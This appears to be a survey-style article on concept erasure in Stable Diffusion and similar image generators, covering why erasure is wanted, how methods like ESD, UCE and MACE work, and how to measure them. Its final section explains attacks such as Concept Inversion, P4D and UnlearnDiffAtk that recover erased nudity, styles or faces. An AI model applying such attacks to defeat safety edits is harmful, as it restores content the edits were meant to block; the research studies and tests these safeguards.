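# Concept erasure in text-to-image diffusion models and attacks that undo it

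## What it means to erase a concept from an image generator

Concept erasure changes a trained image generator so that it stops producing one chosen thing, called the target concept, but still produces everything else. The target can be an artist's style, an object, a particular person or a kind of content such as nudity. Most of the research uses Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model with publicly downloadable weights, which are the numbers set during training that determine what the model draws. Many papers call concept erasure "unlearning", although that word has an older, narrower meaning.

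### How a prompt becomes a picture

A diffusion model learns to draw by learning to clean up noise. During training, developers mix random noise into a picture and have a network estimate the noise they added. They adjust the weights to make this error as small as possible on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)\rVert^2\,\big]$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the added noise, $z_t$ is the noisy picture at step $t$, $c$ is the text paired with the picture, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the noise prediction of a network with weights $\theta$. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise, predicts the noise, subtracts a little of it and repeats, typically for around 50 steps. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the image, and a decoder turns the result into pixels. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*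 (Kim and Qi, 2025) divides the system into three parts: the image compressor with its decoder, the denoising network, and a text encoder that turns the prompt into a list of vectors called the text embedding.

The text embedding reaches the image through cross-attention layers, which *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) added to the denoising network. Each layer computes

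$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where the queries $Q$ come from the half-formed image, the keys $K$ and values $V$ come from the text embedding, and $d$ is the length of a key. Every location in the image compares its query with the key of every word, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and takes in the correspondingly weighted mix of values. A patch that is turning into sky can in this way draw mainly on the word "sky". Several erasure methods work by editing the matrices that produce $K$ and $V$.

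Developers then strengthen the effect of the prompt with guidance, a technique that Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans set out in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022). DALL-E 2, Imagen and Stable Diffusion all adopted it, according to *Generative Models* (2026). At each step the model makes two noise predictions and combines them:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t) + \alpha\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t)\big)$$

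The term $\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t)$ is the prediction without the prompt, which leads towards some plausible image. The bracket is the prediction with the prompt minus the prediction without it, and the guidance scale $\alpha$ multiplies this difference. At 0 the prompt has no effect, at 1 the result is the ordinary prompted prediction, and above 1 it goes further in the same direction. A common setting is 7.5. One network can make both predictions because developers randomly leave out the text during training. Reversing the sign of the difference pushes an image away from a concept, and several of the methods below rely on this.

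### Who wants concepts erased

Much of the demand for concept erasure stems from the training data. Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION-5B, about five billion captioned images from the web. Stable Diffusion's developers warn in the Hugging Face model card that the dataset contains adult material and that products need further safety mechanisms. The model also generates nudity when users don't request it. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) prompted it with only a country's name and the word "body", 100 times for each of 50 countries. A detector found explicit nudity in 35% of the images overall and in more than 75% of those for Japan.

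Living artists have a different complaint, which is that a user can type their name and get images in their style. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska et al., 2023) measured how close these imitations come. Thirteen participants looked at five real works by an artist and a sixth image, then rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the same artist had made it. Genuine works averaged only 3.85. Stable Diffusion's imitations averaged 3.21, about the same as real works by a similar human artist (3.16). By then, artists had sued the makers of Stable Diffusion. *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kumari, Zhang et al., 2023) argues that every creator should be able to opt out at any time. Developers could hardly honour that right by retraining a large model after each request.

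Some requests concern real people, whom users can depict in fake pornography without their consent. Others concern memorised images, which are training pictures that the model reproduces almost exactly. Kumari and colleagues tested eight prompts with this problem and found that on average 60.1% of the generated images were near-copies; for one prompt, all were. The motives for erasure have changed little since. *VisualErase*, an erasure method from October 2026, is again motivated by concerns about copyrighted styles, recognisable identities and explicit content.

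### The alternatives

The obvious way to erase a concept is to remove the unwanted pictures from the training data and train the model again. Stability AI did this for nudity in Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022. Gandikota and colleagues say that retraining requires 150,000 GPU-hours, a figure they take from the model card for version 1.4. On the same 4,703 test prompts, a nudity detector flagged 796 images from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0. Some of the remaining nudity may come from the text encoder, which the filtering did not affect, as Schramowski and colleagues point out. Users complained about the quality of the new version, and within weeks Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) announced less restrictive filtering.

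Versions 1.4 and 2.0 differ in more than their data, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of filtering. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by training the same model on collections that differed only in size and in the share of unsafe images, from 0% to 9.6%. Four safety classifiers then judged 10,000 outputs from each trained model. Filtering lowered the rate of unsafe output without measurably reducing quality. But when they removed every training image that any of the four classifiers flagged, 13.6% of outputs still counted as unsafe.

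Someone who has a model's weights can't switch off the filtering of its training data, but they can train the model on what was left out. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) studied the filtering of children's pictures from training data, using a child wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in for the content such filters should prevent. They found that fine-tuning, a short round of further training, can restore a concept even if the filtering was perfect, and concluded that current filters give open-weight models no protection. When users protested at the loss of nudity in Stable Diffusion 2.0, Stability AI's founder Emad Mostaque answered that they could fine-tune the model with such content themselves, The Decoder reported. Filtering also requires another full training run whenever the definition of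 unwanted content changes, for instance after a change in copyright law.

Filtering a generator's output takes far less computation than retraining it. Stable Diffusion came with an image classifier that checks each finished picture and withholds it if it looks explicit. This filter is separate from the generator, so anyone who runs the model themselves can leave it out. Schramowski and colleagues found a public website that returned pictures the filter would have withheld, apparently without restriction.

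Safe Latent Diffusion, proposed by Schramowski and colleagues, steers the model as it generates an image. At each step it makes an extra noise prediction for a written description of inappropriate content, and pushes the image away from that description wherever the prompt is leading towards it. This needs no training, and at the strongest setting it reduced the share of inappropriate images on the test prompts from 39% to 9%. But the steering is part of the generation procedure, so a person with the weights can run the ordinary procedure instead. It also works only because the model has learned what inappropriate content looks like, so Schramowski and colleagues advise against removing all such material from the training data.

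Artists can also add small perturbations to their pictures before posting them, which *A Comprehensive Survey on Visual Concept Mining in Text-to-image Diffusion Models* (2025) classes as "passive" erasure. This may stop future models from learning a style, but it does not affect models that have already learned it.

Concept erasure changes the model's weights, as retraining does, but aims to keep the time and compute closer to what a filter requires. Kumari and colleagues' method takes about five minutes per concept.

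### Three senses of "erased"

In the weakest sense, a concept is erased if the model does not produce it when a prompt names it. Kim and Qi likewise define the goal as ensuring that a prompt that includes the concept does not lead to an image typical of it.

In a more demanding sense, a concept is erased only if no input produces it. *Receler* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2023) aims for erasure that holds for "any paraphrased or learned prompts", where a learned prompt is one found by an optimisation procedure. *On the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Beerens, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) calls an erased model robust only if it consistently fails to produce the concept under any adversarial prompt, meaning one found by searching for prompts that produce the concept. Someone with the weights can also use inputs other than prompts, by feeding the network a text embedding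 that corresponds to no words or by choosing the starting noise. Erasure that holds for every input is removal, while avoidance means that the model can still draw the concept but has learned to turn away from it. Many existing methods are designed for something like avoidance. *VisualErase* describes them as redirecting the model to other content when the text relates to the target.

Finally, "erased" can mean that the model is equivalent to one that never learned the concept. This sense comes from the older meaning of machine unlearning, which is to cancel the influence of particular training data. The benchmark, often called the "gold standard", is a model trained from scratch without that data.

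An artist's style shows how much these senses of erasure differ. Kumari and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion in several ways and then misspelt the name as "Van Gough". When they had changed only the text embedding of the name, the style came back. That model had lost the style only under its correct name, whereas a model that had never learned the style could not have produced it under any spelling. When they had changed the cross-attention layers instead, the misspelling no longer worked, but a request for a "starry night painting" still produced the famous picture. They could erase that phrase too once they had noticed it, but this fixes only known gaps, and a model that passes a list of test prompts may still produce the style from another.

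Stable Diffusion 2.0 is an unusual example of this. Users found that adding "in the style of" and an artist's name to a prompt no longer worked. Fortune (2022) reported Mostaque's explanation that the new version encodes its input differently, and that the company had not removed the artists' pictures from the training data, although many users assumed it had.

### Erasing a concept and deleting training images

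Erasing a concept in the "as if never learned" sense does not guarantee erasure in the other senses. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator whose developers trained it only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data therefore contained no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. It still generates a recognisable Mickey Mouse, because the licensed pictures include people's own photographs from places like Disney World.

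Concepts are hard to erase because they have no definite list of training images. Someone who asks a company to delete their photographs can, at least in principle, name the files. But a model may have learned nudity or a painter's style from a large and unknown part of its data, a point Gandikota and colleagues stress when they distinguish their work from unlearning. Bogen and colleagues use Spiderman to show how hard it is to decide which images to delete. Deleting only the copyrighted images would leave pictures of people in Halloween costumes, while deleting everything to do with comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue would damage much else.

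Preventing a model from drawing a concept does not delete anyone's data from its training, so concept erasure would probably not satisfy a law that requires deletion.

### The claim of permanence

In 2023, Gandikota and colleagues wrote that because their method, Erased Stable Diffusion, changes the model permanently, it "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". They made a much weaker claim later in the paper, where they said erasure cannot be "easily" circumvented, and on their project page, where they called it "not easy to circumvent". Kumari and colleagues, who published concept ablation the same year, said that a user with the weights could re-introduce an erased concept. They also could not rule out that someone without the weights could recover it by searching for the right prompt.

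Taken literally, the strong claim requires removing the concept from the model and also preventing further training from restoring it, because anyone who has the weights can keep training them.

### How researchers measure erasure

The usual test for nudity is I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), the 4,703 prompts used to compare versions 1.4 and 2.0. Schramowski and colleagues built it from real users' prompts. They chose 26 keywords covering seven categories (hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity), searched a public gallery of Stable Diffusion images for each keyword, and collected the prompts for up to 250 of the top results. An automatic scorer rated only 1.5% of these prompts as toxic. I2P therefore mostly tests whether a model produces unwanted content that the prompt doesn't name, and a list of banned words would do little to prevent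 that.

Classifiers then check the images. NudeNet detects exposed body parts, and Q16 flags a wider range of inappropriate content. Both make mistakes. Under the strongest steering used by Schramowski and colleagues, Q16 still flagged 9% of images, but they estimate that its false alarm rate is about the same, so many of those images may be harmless. For objects, Gandikota and colleagues generate 500 images per class and count how often ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, recognises the object. It recognised 99.6% of the original model's French horns but only 15.6% of its cassette players, so a low score for cassette players after erasure is little evidence that they were erased. For styles, Beerens and colleagues use a second diffusion model to pick the most likely artist from a list of 50 categories. UnlearnCanvas, a later benchmark, scores styles and objects together. The same kinds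 of classifier can also measure retention, which is how well the erased model still produces everything other than the target.

Researchers measure an attack by its success rate, the share of test prompts, or of generated images, for which a classifier finds the target concept in the erased model's output. This rate needs to be compared with how often the concept appears without an attack. Beerens and colleagues tested six models from which other researchers had erased Van Gogh's style, and without any attack the style still appeared in 0.8% to 52.8% of the images, depending on the model.

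## How the erasure methods change the model

Most erasure methods briefly fine-tune the denoising network. They differ in what noise they train it to predict when a prompt names the target concept. Most later work builds on two methods from 2023. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) pushes the prediction away from the target concept, while concept ablation trains the network to make the prediction it would make for an anchor concept, such as "cat" for "Grumpy Cat".

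### Erased Stable Diffusion

Gandikota and colleagues start from the images that the original model, with weights $\theta^*$, would produce. They look for new weights $\theta$ that make an image $x$ rarer the more clearly it shows the concept $c$:

$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c\,|\,x)^{\eta}}$$

Here $P_{\theta^*}(x)$ is the probability that the original model produces the image $x$, $P_{\theta^*}(c\,|\,x)$ is the probability that $c$ describes $x$, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure.

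Nobody can easily calculate these probabilities, but the method does not need them. A noise prediction already gives, up to sign and scale, the direction in which to change a noisy image to make it more probable. Mathematically, this direction is the gradient of the logarithm of the probability. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction, and Bayes' rule replaces $P(c\,|\,x)$ with $P(x\,|\,c)P(c)/P(x)$. The factor $P(c)$ is the same for every image, so its gradient is zero and it drops out:

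$$\nabla \log P_\theta(x) = \nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(x) - \eta\,\big(\nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(x\,|\,c) - \nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(x)\big)$$

Putting a noise prediction in place of each gradient gives the training target:

$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t)\big]$$

This is the guidance formula with a negative scale, $\alpha = -\eta$. Safe Latent Diffusion steers away from a concept each time it generates an image, whereas ESD trains the steering into the weights.

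The training needs only the name of the concept, with no pictures. At each step, the model being trained partly generates an image from the prompt $c$. A frozen copy of the original model then predicts the noise in this partial image twice, once with the prompt and once without, and the formula combines the two predictions into the target. Gandikota and colleagues repeat this step 1,000 times, using one image each time.

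In the derivation, the formula for $P_\theta(x)$ applies to every image the model might produce, but training sets a new target only for predictions made with the prompt $c$, not for those made without a prompt.

### Which layers to train

The effect of this training depends on which weights it changes. The cross-attention layers respond to the words of the prompt, while other layers help to draw a car whether or not the prompt contains the word "car". Gandikota and colleagues therefore propose two versions. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, which suits an artist's style because the erasure should take effect when a prompt names the artist. When they erased Van Gogh's style by training the other layers instead, other artists' styles also lost some of their features. ESD-u trains everything except cross-attention and is intended for nudity and whole classes of objects. Its broader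 effect is useful for nudity because many prompts lead to nude images without mentioning nudity.

The original results are from 2023 and used Stable Diffusion 1.4. On the I2P prompts, ESD-u reduced the number of images with detected nudity from 796 to 134. The 13 participants in the imitation study also rated images made with methods meant to avoid the artist's style. On the 1-to-5 scale, ESD-x averaged 1.12, Safe Latent Diffusion 2.00, and a negative prompt (steering away from the artist's name during generation) 2.22.

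Objects were harder to erase. Across ten classes, with a separate model for each, the share of images in which the classifier recognised the erased object fell from 78.2% to 12.6%. Accuracy on the other nine classes also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%, and erasing "French horn" lowered it to 49.4%. Recognition of "church" fell only from 73.8% to 54.2% after erasure, and the model tended to leave out the crosses but still draw the building.

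Raising $\eta$ erases more of the target concept but also does more damage to images of other things. At $\eta = 1$, ESD-u removed 83% of the nudity and reduced classification accuracy on images of ordinary objects by 7%. At $\eta = 3$ the figures were 88% and 14%, and at $\eta = 10$ they were 92% and 34%.

### Concept ablation

Kumari and colleagues first tried to erase a concept by maximizing the model's training error on it. The pictures became increasingly noisy, and pictures of related concepts got worse too. The researchers concluded that the model had to be given something else to draw, so they let the user choose an anchor concept that is broader than the target or similar to it.

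The training data for replacing Grumpy Cat with an ordinary cat started with 200 prompts about cats, written by ChatGPT. The original model generated 1,000 images from these prompts, and "cat" was then changed to "Grumpy Cat" in each prompt. Each training example therefore has a picture of an ordinary cat, an anchor prompt $a$ that describes it, and a target prompt $c$ that wrongly calls it Grumpy Cat. For styles, the pictures are generic paintings, and the target prompt adds "in the style of" and the artist's name.

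The model-based version of the method adds noise to the picture and trains the prediction for the target prompt to match the prediction for the anchor prompt:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big[\,w_t\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t, a, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)\rVert\,\big]$$

The weight $w_t$ depends on the step. In principle the anchor prediction should come from a frozen copy of the model. To save memory, Kumari and colleagues take it from the model being trained but don't pass gradients through it. They also train the model on cat pictures with correct prompts, because "Grumpy Cat" contains the word "cat" and the edit could otherwise worsen its pictures of ordinary cats.

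The noise-based version uses the noise $\epsilon$ that was actually added to the picture as the target:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big[\,w_t\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)\rVert\,\big]$$

This is ordinary diffusion training on deliberately mislabelled pictures. The model-based version learned faster and damaged related concepts less. A likely reason is that the added noise is random, while the anchor prediction is roughly the average of that noise, which makes it a steadier target.

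A toy example shows how ESD and ablation differ. Suppose a noise prediction were a single number, and for some noisy image the frozen model predicted 0.2 with no prompt, 0.8 for "Grumpy Cat" and 0.5 for "cat". At $\eta = 1$, ESD trains the "Grumpy Cat" prediction towards

$$0.2 - (0.8 - 0.2) = -0.4$$

and ablation trains it towards 0.5. Guidance then widens the gap. At the common scale of 7.5, and if the prediction without a prompt stays at 0.2, the original model arrives at $0.2 + 7.5 \times 0.6 = 4.7$. The ablated model arrives at 2.45, exactly as it would for "cat". The ESD model arrives at −4.3, which is far from Grumpy Cat but does not correspond to anything in particular.

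Kumari and colleagues compared training the text embedding of the target's name, the key and value matrices in cross-attention, and the whole denoising network. All three worked on the exact name, but training only the embedding failed on the misspelling "Van Gough", presumably because a misspelt name reaches the model through other vectors that the training didn't change. Training the cross-attention matrices avoided this problem but did slightly more damage to related concepts. For memorised images, training the whole network worked best and reduced the average share of near-copies from 60.1% to 0.3%.

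### Unified Concept Editing

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, do without training altogether. Their method (UCE) edits only the cross-attention matrices that turn text embeddings into keys and values. Let $W_{\text{old}}$ be one of these matrices, $c_i$ the embedding of a concept to erase, $a_i$ that of its anchor, and $p_j$ that of a concept to preserve. UCE looks for the new matrix $W$ that minimises

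$$\sum_i \lVert W c_i - W_{\text{old}}\, a_i \rVert^2 + \sum_j \lVert W p_j - W_{\text{old}}\, p_j \rVert^2$$

The first sum makes the matrix treat "Kelly McKernan", the name of a living artist, as the original matrix treated "art". The second keeps its output for the preserved concepts as it was. Because the expression is quadratic in $W$, a formula gives the minimum directly:

$$W = \Big(\sum_i W_{\text{old}}\, a_i c_i^{T} + \sum_j W_{\text{old}}\, p_j p_j^{T}\Big)\Big(\sum_i c_i c_i^{T} + \sum_j p_j p_j^{T}\Big)^{-1}$$

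The edit takes less than a minute, while ablation takes about five. The edit could satisfy both sums perfectly if the embeddings of the erased and preserved concepts were at right angles to each other, but real embeddings overlap. Changing the output for one name therefore also shifts the output for similar names, and longer lists force more compromises.

On the same ten object classes as ESD, UCE reduced recognition of the erased class from 78.2% to 2.6%, while the other classes averaged 79.8%, slightly higher than with the original model. It could erase up to 100 artists before image quality suffered. Quality is usually measured by FID, a statistical distance between generated images and real photographs, where lower is better. FID was 14.49 for the original model, 15.09 after 100 erasures and 72.40 after 500.

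The limit of 100 artists depends on what else the edit protects. Gandikota and colleagues used a set of 1,000 artists and protected all those they did not erase. In *MACE*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) used UCE to erase 100 artists while protecting only 100 others, and its FID rose to 77.72.

### Erasing a hundred people at once

MACE ("mass concept erasure") is Lu and colleagues' method for long lists of names. It addresses a weakness in edits that focus on the target's name. The text encoder mixes information between words, so the vectors for the rest of the prompt also carry traces of the target. When Lu and colleagues replaced the vector for "puppy" with the vector for the end-of-prompt marker, the model still drew a puppy.

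MACE first changes the key and value matrices, using a formula much like UCE's, so that the other words in a prompt about an airplane produce the keys and values they would have in a prompt about the sky. This step deliberately leaves the word "airplane" itself alone.

Next, MACE trains a separate LoRA for each target. A LoRA is a small add-on made of two narrow matrices whose product is added to a large one. Lu and colleagues generate eight pictures of the target, mark where it appears in each, and train the LoRA to stop those parts of the picture from attending to the target's name. Most of this training uses the later, less noisy steps of generation. In the early steps, the face is still vague and could become anyone's, so changing those steps to erase Bill Clinton could also affect Bill Murray.

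Finally, MACE uses another formula to merge the add-ons into a single matrix. This matrix reproduces each add-on's output for its own target and the original output for everything else.

Lu and colleagues tested the method on 200 celebrities whom Stable Diffusion 1.4 draws recognisably, erasing 100 and keeping the rest. A face-recognition program identified the erased celebrities in 4.31% of their portraits, down from 96.48% before erasure. For the retained celebrities, the rate fell from 93.88% to 84.56%. Each stage of the method contributed. The first stage alone left 67.79% of the erased celebrities' portraits recognisable. Simply summing the add-ons, without the emphasis on later steps, erased almost all the celebrities it was meant to, but left only 32.16% of the retained celebrities' portraits recognisable.

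ESD also erased the celebrities, but the resulting images often contained no face. The toy example suggests this happens because ESD moves the model's output away from a person without moving it towards anyone else.

Erasing more concepts does more damage to the ones the model should keep. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) reran MACE in *One Image is Worth a Thousand Words* and found that retained celebrities stayed recognisable in 93.55% of portraits after one erasure, 92.51% after ten and 85.11% after 100. MACE also requires a diffusion model because it trains on noise-removal steps, which are absent from autoregressive generators that build an image piece by piece. UCE can still edit any generator with suitable cross-attention matrices, according to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026).

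### Choosing a better anchor

In 2023, Kumari and colleagues could erase Grumpy Cat using either "British Shorthair Cat" or "Felidae", the cat family, as the anchor. The choice of anchor seemed to matter little for whether Grumpy Cat disappeared, which is what they compared, but it may matter more for what happens to other concepts.

Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, measured how erasing one concept affects others, using 25 concepts in five groups, such as dogs and vehicles. When they erased "English springer" towards an empty prompt, the other dogs degraded most. The only distant concepts that degraded noticeably were ones the model already drew poorly, such as the oboe. They then tried other anchors in place of the empty prompt. A synonym did little damage to other concepts but also erased little. An unrelated concept did about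 as much damage as the empty prompt. The best anchor in every group was a closely related concept that was not a synonym, such as "Clumber spaniel" for "English springer" or "moving van" for "garbage truck".

Their method, Adaptive Guided Erasure, finds such anchors automatically. Leaving out the noisy image and the step, it solves

$$\min_\theta \max_a \; \lVert \epsilon_\theta(c) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(a)\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(a) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(a)\rVert^2$$

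where $\lambda$ balances the two terms. The search over anchors $a$ tries to make the sum large. The first term favours anchors that look different from the target, which rules out synonyms. The second favours anchors that the edit has already disturbed, which are usually the target's neighbours. Training then makes the sum small, so it redirects the target to the chosen anchor and repairs the anchor at the same time. The anchor can be a blend of several words.

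Bui and colleagues compared the methods by erasing five of the ten object classes at once:

| Method | Erased classes still recognised | Other classes recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| ESD | 4.5% | 41.2% |
| Concept ablation | 1.6% | 44.2% |
| UCE | 0% | 23.4% |
| MACE | 0.7% | 47.4% |
| Adaptive Guided Erasure | 1.9% | 73.6% |

UCE barely affected other classes when it erased one class at a time, but it has the worst retention in this comparison. Results for concept ablation also vary between studies. It erased almost nothing in Lu and colleagues' test on ten everyday classes, such as cats and airplanes, where a classifier still recognised the target in 98.34% of images. A method's ranking therefore depends heavily on the task and settings.

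Researchers have since automated the choice of anchor in several ways. *SELECT* (2025) picks an anchor for each target before erasure begins, so other erasure methods can use the anchor. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) has a language model name the target's immediate parent category. *GRACE* (2026) derives the anchor from the training prompt by subtracting the part of the prompt's embedding that points in the direction of the target, which leaves whatever else the prompt describes. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) still has the user supply anchors, such as "laptop" for "MacBook".

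How much a good anchor helps also depends on the method. In *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026), the erased object remained recognisable in an average of 4.61% of images with carefully chosen anchors, 6.20% with random anchors and 7.38% with an empty prompt. Retention was close to 98% in all three cases. When the same method erased 100 celebrities, even the anchor "car" preserved other celebrities better than an empty prompt did (94.68% against 91.58%).

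### Using pictures as the target

An anchor is still text, and text describes a visual concept incompletely. Li and colleagues tried to erase nudity with ESD by targeting more and more words for nudity. The erasure soon stopped improving, while image quality got worse.

Co-Erasing keeps ESD's training target but describes the concept with pictures as well as a word. The original model generates pictures of the target, and an image encoder turns them into vectors that enter cross-attention alongside the text during training. A filter emphasises the parts of the pictures that match the word, so that erasing "church" concentrates on crosses and Gothic windows and ignores trees. After erasure with the word alone, 20.42% of the test prompts still produced nudity without any attack. Adding pictures reduced this to 4.30% but raised FID from 17.29 to 22.98. Adding the filter as well reduced nudity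 to 0.85% and brought FID down to 18.77. Real photographs worked less well than the model's own pictures, probably because they do not match what the model has learned. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) warns that erasing with pictures can also suppress unrelated concepts that share a shape or pose with the target.

*VisualErase*, from October 2026, uses pictures to specify what the model should draw instead. Its developers take images that show the concept and edit it out, leaving the rest of the scene as it was. They repaint Van Gogh-style pictures realistically, give Taylor Swift a different face, and add clothes to nude figures. If $z^{\text{src}}$ is the compressed original and $z^{\text{ref}}$ the edited version, the noisy training image is $z_t = \alpha_t z^{\text{src}} + \sigma_t \epsilon$, where $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ set the proportions of picture and noise. The training target is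 the noise prediction that would lead from this noisy original to the edited picture:

$$\epsilon^{\text{redir}}_t = \frac{z_t - \alpha_t z^{\text{ref}}}{\sigma_t}$$

The model learns this target both with the prompt and without one, which fills the gap in ESD's training. Another loss term keeps the model's predictions for the edited pictures close to those of the original model.

Erasing Van Gogh's style in this way takes 14.2 minutes on an H100 chip. Under ordinary prompts, a classifier's recognition of the style fell from 76% to 0%, while FID rose only from 14.0 to 14.7. Without the term that protects the edited pictures, FID rose to 22.0. Training without a prompt mattered most for robustness. With only the prompted half of the training, an attack that uses no text recovered the style in 66% of cases, compared with none after the full training. Even with both halves, the attack succeeded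 in 46% of cases when the training changed only the key and value matrices in cross-attention, the ones UCE and MACE edit.

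## Attacks that bring erased concepts back

An attack on an erased model searches for an input that makes the model produce the erased concept again. The attacks described here do not change the model's weights, and they differ in the access they require and the kind of input they search for. Concept Inversion requires access to the weights and can use any text embedding, even one that does not correspond to any existing word. P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk also require access to the weights but use only real words and word fragments. Ring-A-Bell requires only a text encoder.

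### Concept Inversion

In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024) adapted Textual Inversion, a technique for teaching an image generator a user's own subject, such as a particular toy. Textual Inversion adds a made-up word to the vocabulary and adjusts the word's vector until the model can reproduce a few example pictures. Pham and colleagues apply it to an erased model, with pictures of the target concept as the examples. If $v$ is the text embedding that contains the new word, they look for

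$$\min_v \; \mathbb{E}\,\big[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, v, t)\rVert^2\,\big]$$

This is the usual training loss of a diffusion model, except that the erased model's weights $\theta$ stay fixed and only the new word's vector changes.

They attacked all seven methods they knew had been published for Stable Diffusion by September 2023. Two of these, negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion, only steer generation. The other five change the weights. They are ESD, UCE, concept ablation, Forget-Me-Not (which trains the model to ignore the target's name) and Selective Amnesia (which trains it to draw substitute images). The table shows how often a classifier recognised the target, first when the prompt named it and then when the prompt used the learned word instead. The objects are the ten classes used to test ESD, and the celebrities are Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie.

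| Method | Objects, by name | Objects, learned word | Celebrities, by name | Celebrities, learned word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.9% | – | 90.9% | – |
| ESD | 0.2% | 60.1% | 0.4% | 60.7% |
| UCE | 2.9% | 59.4% | 0.0% | 62.3% |
| Concept ablation | 0.04% | 45.5% | 1.9% | 76.6% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 3.9% | 44.6% | 0.3% | 47.0% |
| Selective Amnesia | 10.6% | 40.3% | 4.8% | 67.1% |
| Negative prompt | 28.6% | 76.2% | 44.7% | 73.2% |
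| Safe Latent Diffusion (medium) | 23.0% | 79.5% | 5.0% | 72.3% |

Results for individual objects vary widely around the averages. With ESD, recognition of churches rose from 0.8% to 87.4%, higher than the original model's 79.6%. Recognition of golf balls reached only 28.6%, compared with 96.2% for the original model.

For artists' styles, 50 participants rated how closely images resembled real works, much as in Gandikota and colleagues' imitation study. Their average rating across ESD, UCE and the two steering methods rose from 1.31 out of 5 before the attack to 3.85 after it. The attacked models scored higher than the original Stable Diffusion. Pham and colleagues found that in the few cases where Concept Inversion failed, the erased model also drew unrelated things badly.

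### Searching for real words

Users can't type a learned embedding into an ordinary prompt box, so P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk search among tokens, the words and word fragments in the text encoder's vocabulary. They still need the erased model's weights to calculate how changing the prompt would affect the noise prediction.

P4D, which Chin, Jiang and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Prompting4Debugging*, uses the unerased model as a guide. The original model, with weights $\theta^*$, draws the target concept from a prompt $c$. P4D then looks for another prompt $c'$ that leads the erased model to the same noise prediction for a noisy version of that picture:

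$$\min_{c'} \; \lVert \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c', t)\rVert^2$$

If both models remove the same noise at each step, they should produce similar pictures. Chin and colleagues tested P4D against ESD, negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion on the I2P prompts. P4D could turn about half of the prompts that these methods had handled safely into ones that produced the unwanted content.

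Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *To Generate or Not?*, developed UnlearnDiffAtk at the same time and did without the original model. They relied on the "diffusion classifier", the observation that a model trained to draw pictures from text can also recognise what a picture shows. Suppose someone adds noise to a picture of a church and has the model predict that noise twice, once with the prompt "church" and once with "parachute". The prediction will usually be more accurate with the prompt that fits. Let $L(c)$ be the average squared error of the noise prediction with prompt $c$. If all prompts are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the approximate probability that prompt $c_i$ describes the picture $x$:

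$$p_\theta(c_i\,|\,x) \approx \frac{\exp(-L(c_i))}{\sum_j \exp(-L(c_j))}$$

UnlearnDiffAtk starts with a picture of the target concept and looks for the prompt $c'$ that the erased model, used as a classifier, would rate as its most probable description. This is the same as minimising the sum of $\exp(L(c') - L(c_j))$ over all the other prompts $c_j$. Calculating so many errors would be slow, and it is unclear which other prompts to include. But the exponential function is convex, so each term in the sum is at most

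$$\tfrac{1}{2}\exp(2L(c')) + \tfrac{1}{2}\exp(-2L(c_j))$$

The second part does not depend on $c'$. To make this upper bound small, the attack only has to make $L(c')$ small, so it does not need the other prompts.

UnlearnDiffAtk has the same objective as Concept Inversion, but it searches over three to five tokens added to an existing prompt, while Concept Inversion can choose any vector. It compares the erased model's prediction with the noise that the attacker added to the picture, so unlike P4D, it doesn't need the original model to produce a target prediction. The information about the concept comes from the picture, which can have any source. Zhang and colleagues mostly used pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the model that ESD had altered, but pictures from version 2.1 worked about as well. On the I2P prompts, UnlearnDiffAtk averaged 26 minutes per prompt, compared with 35 for P4D.

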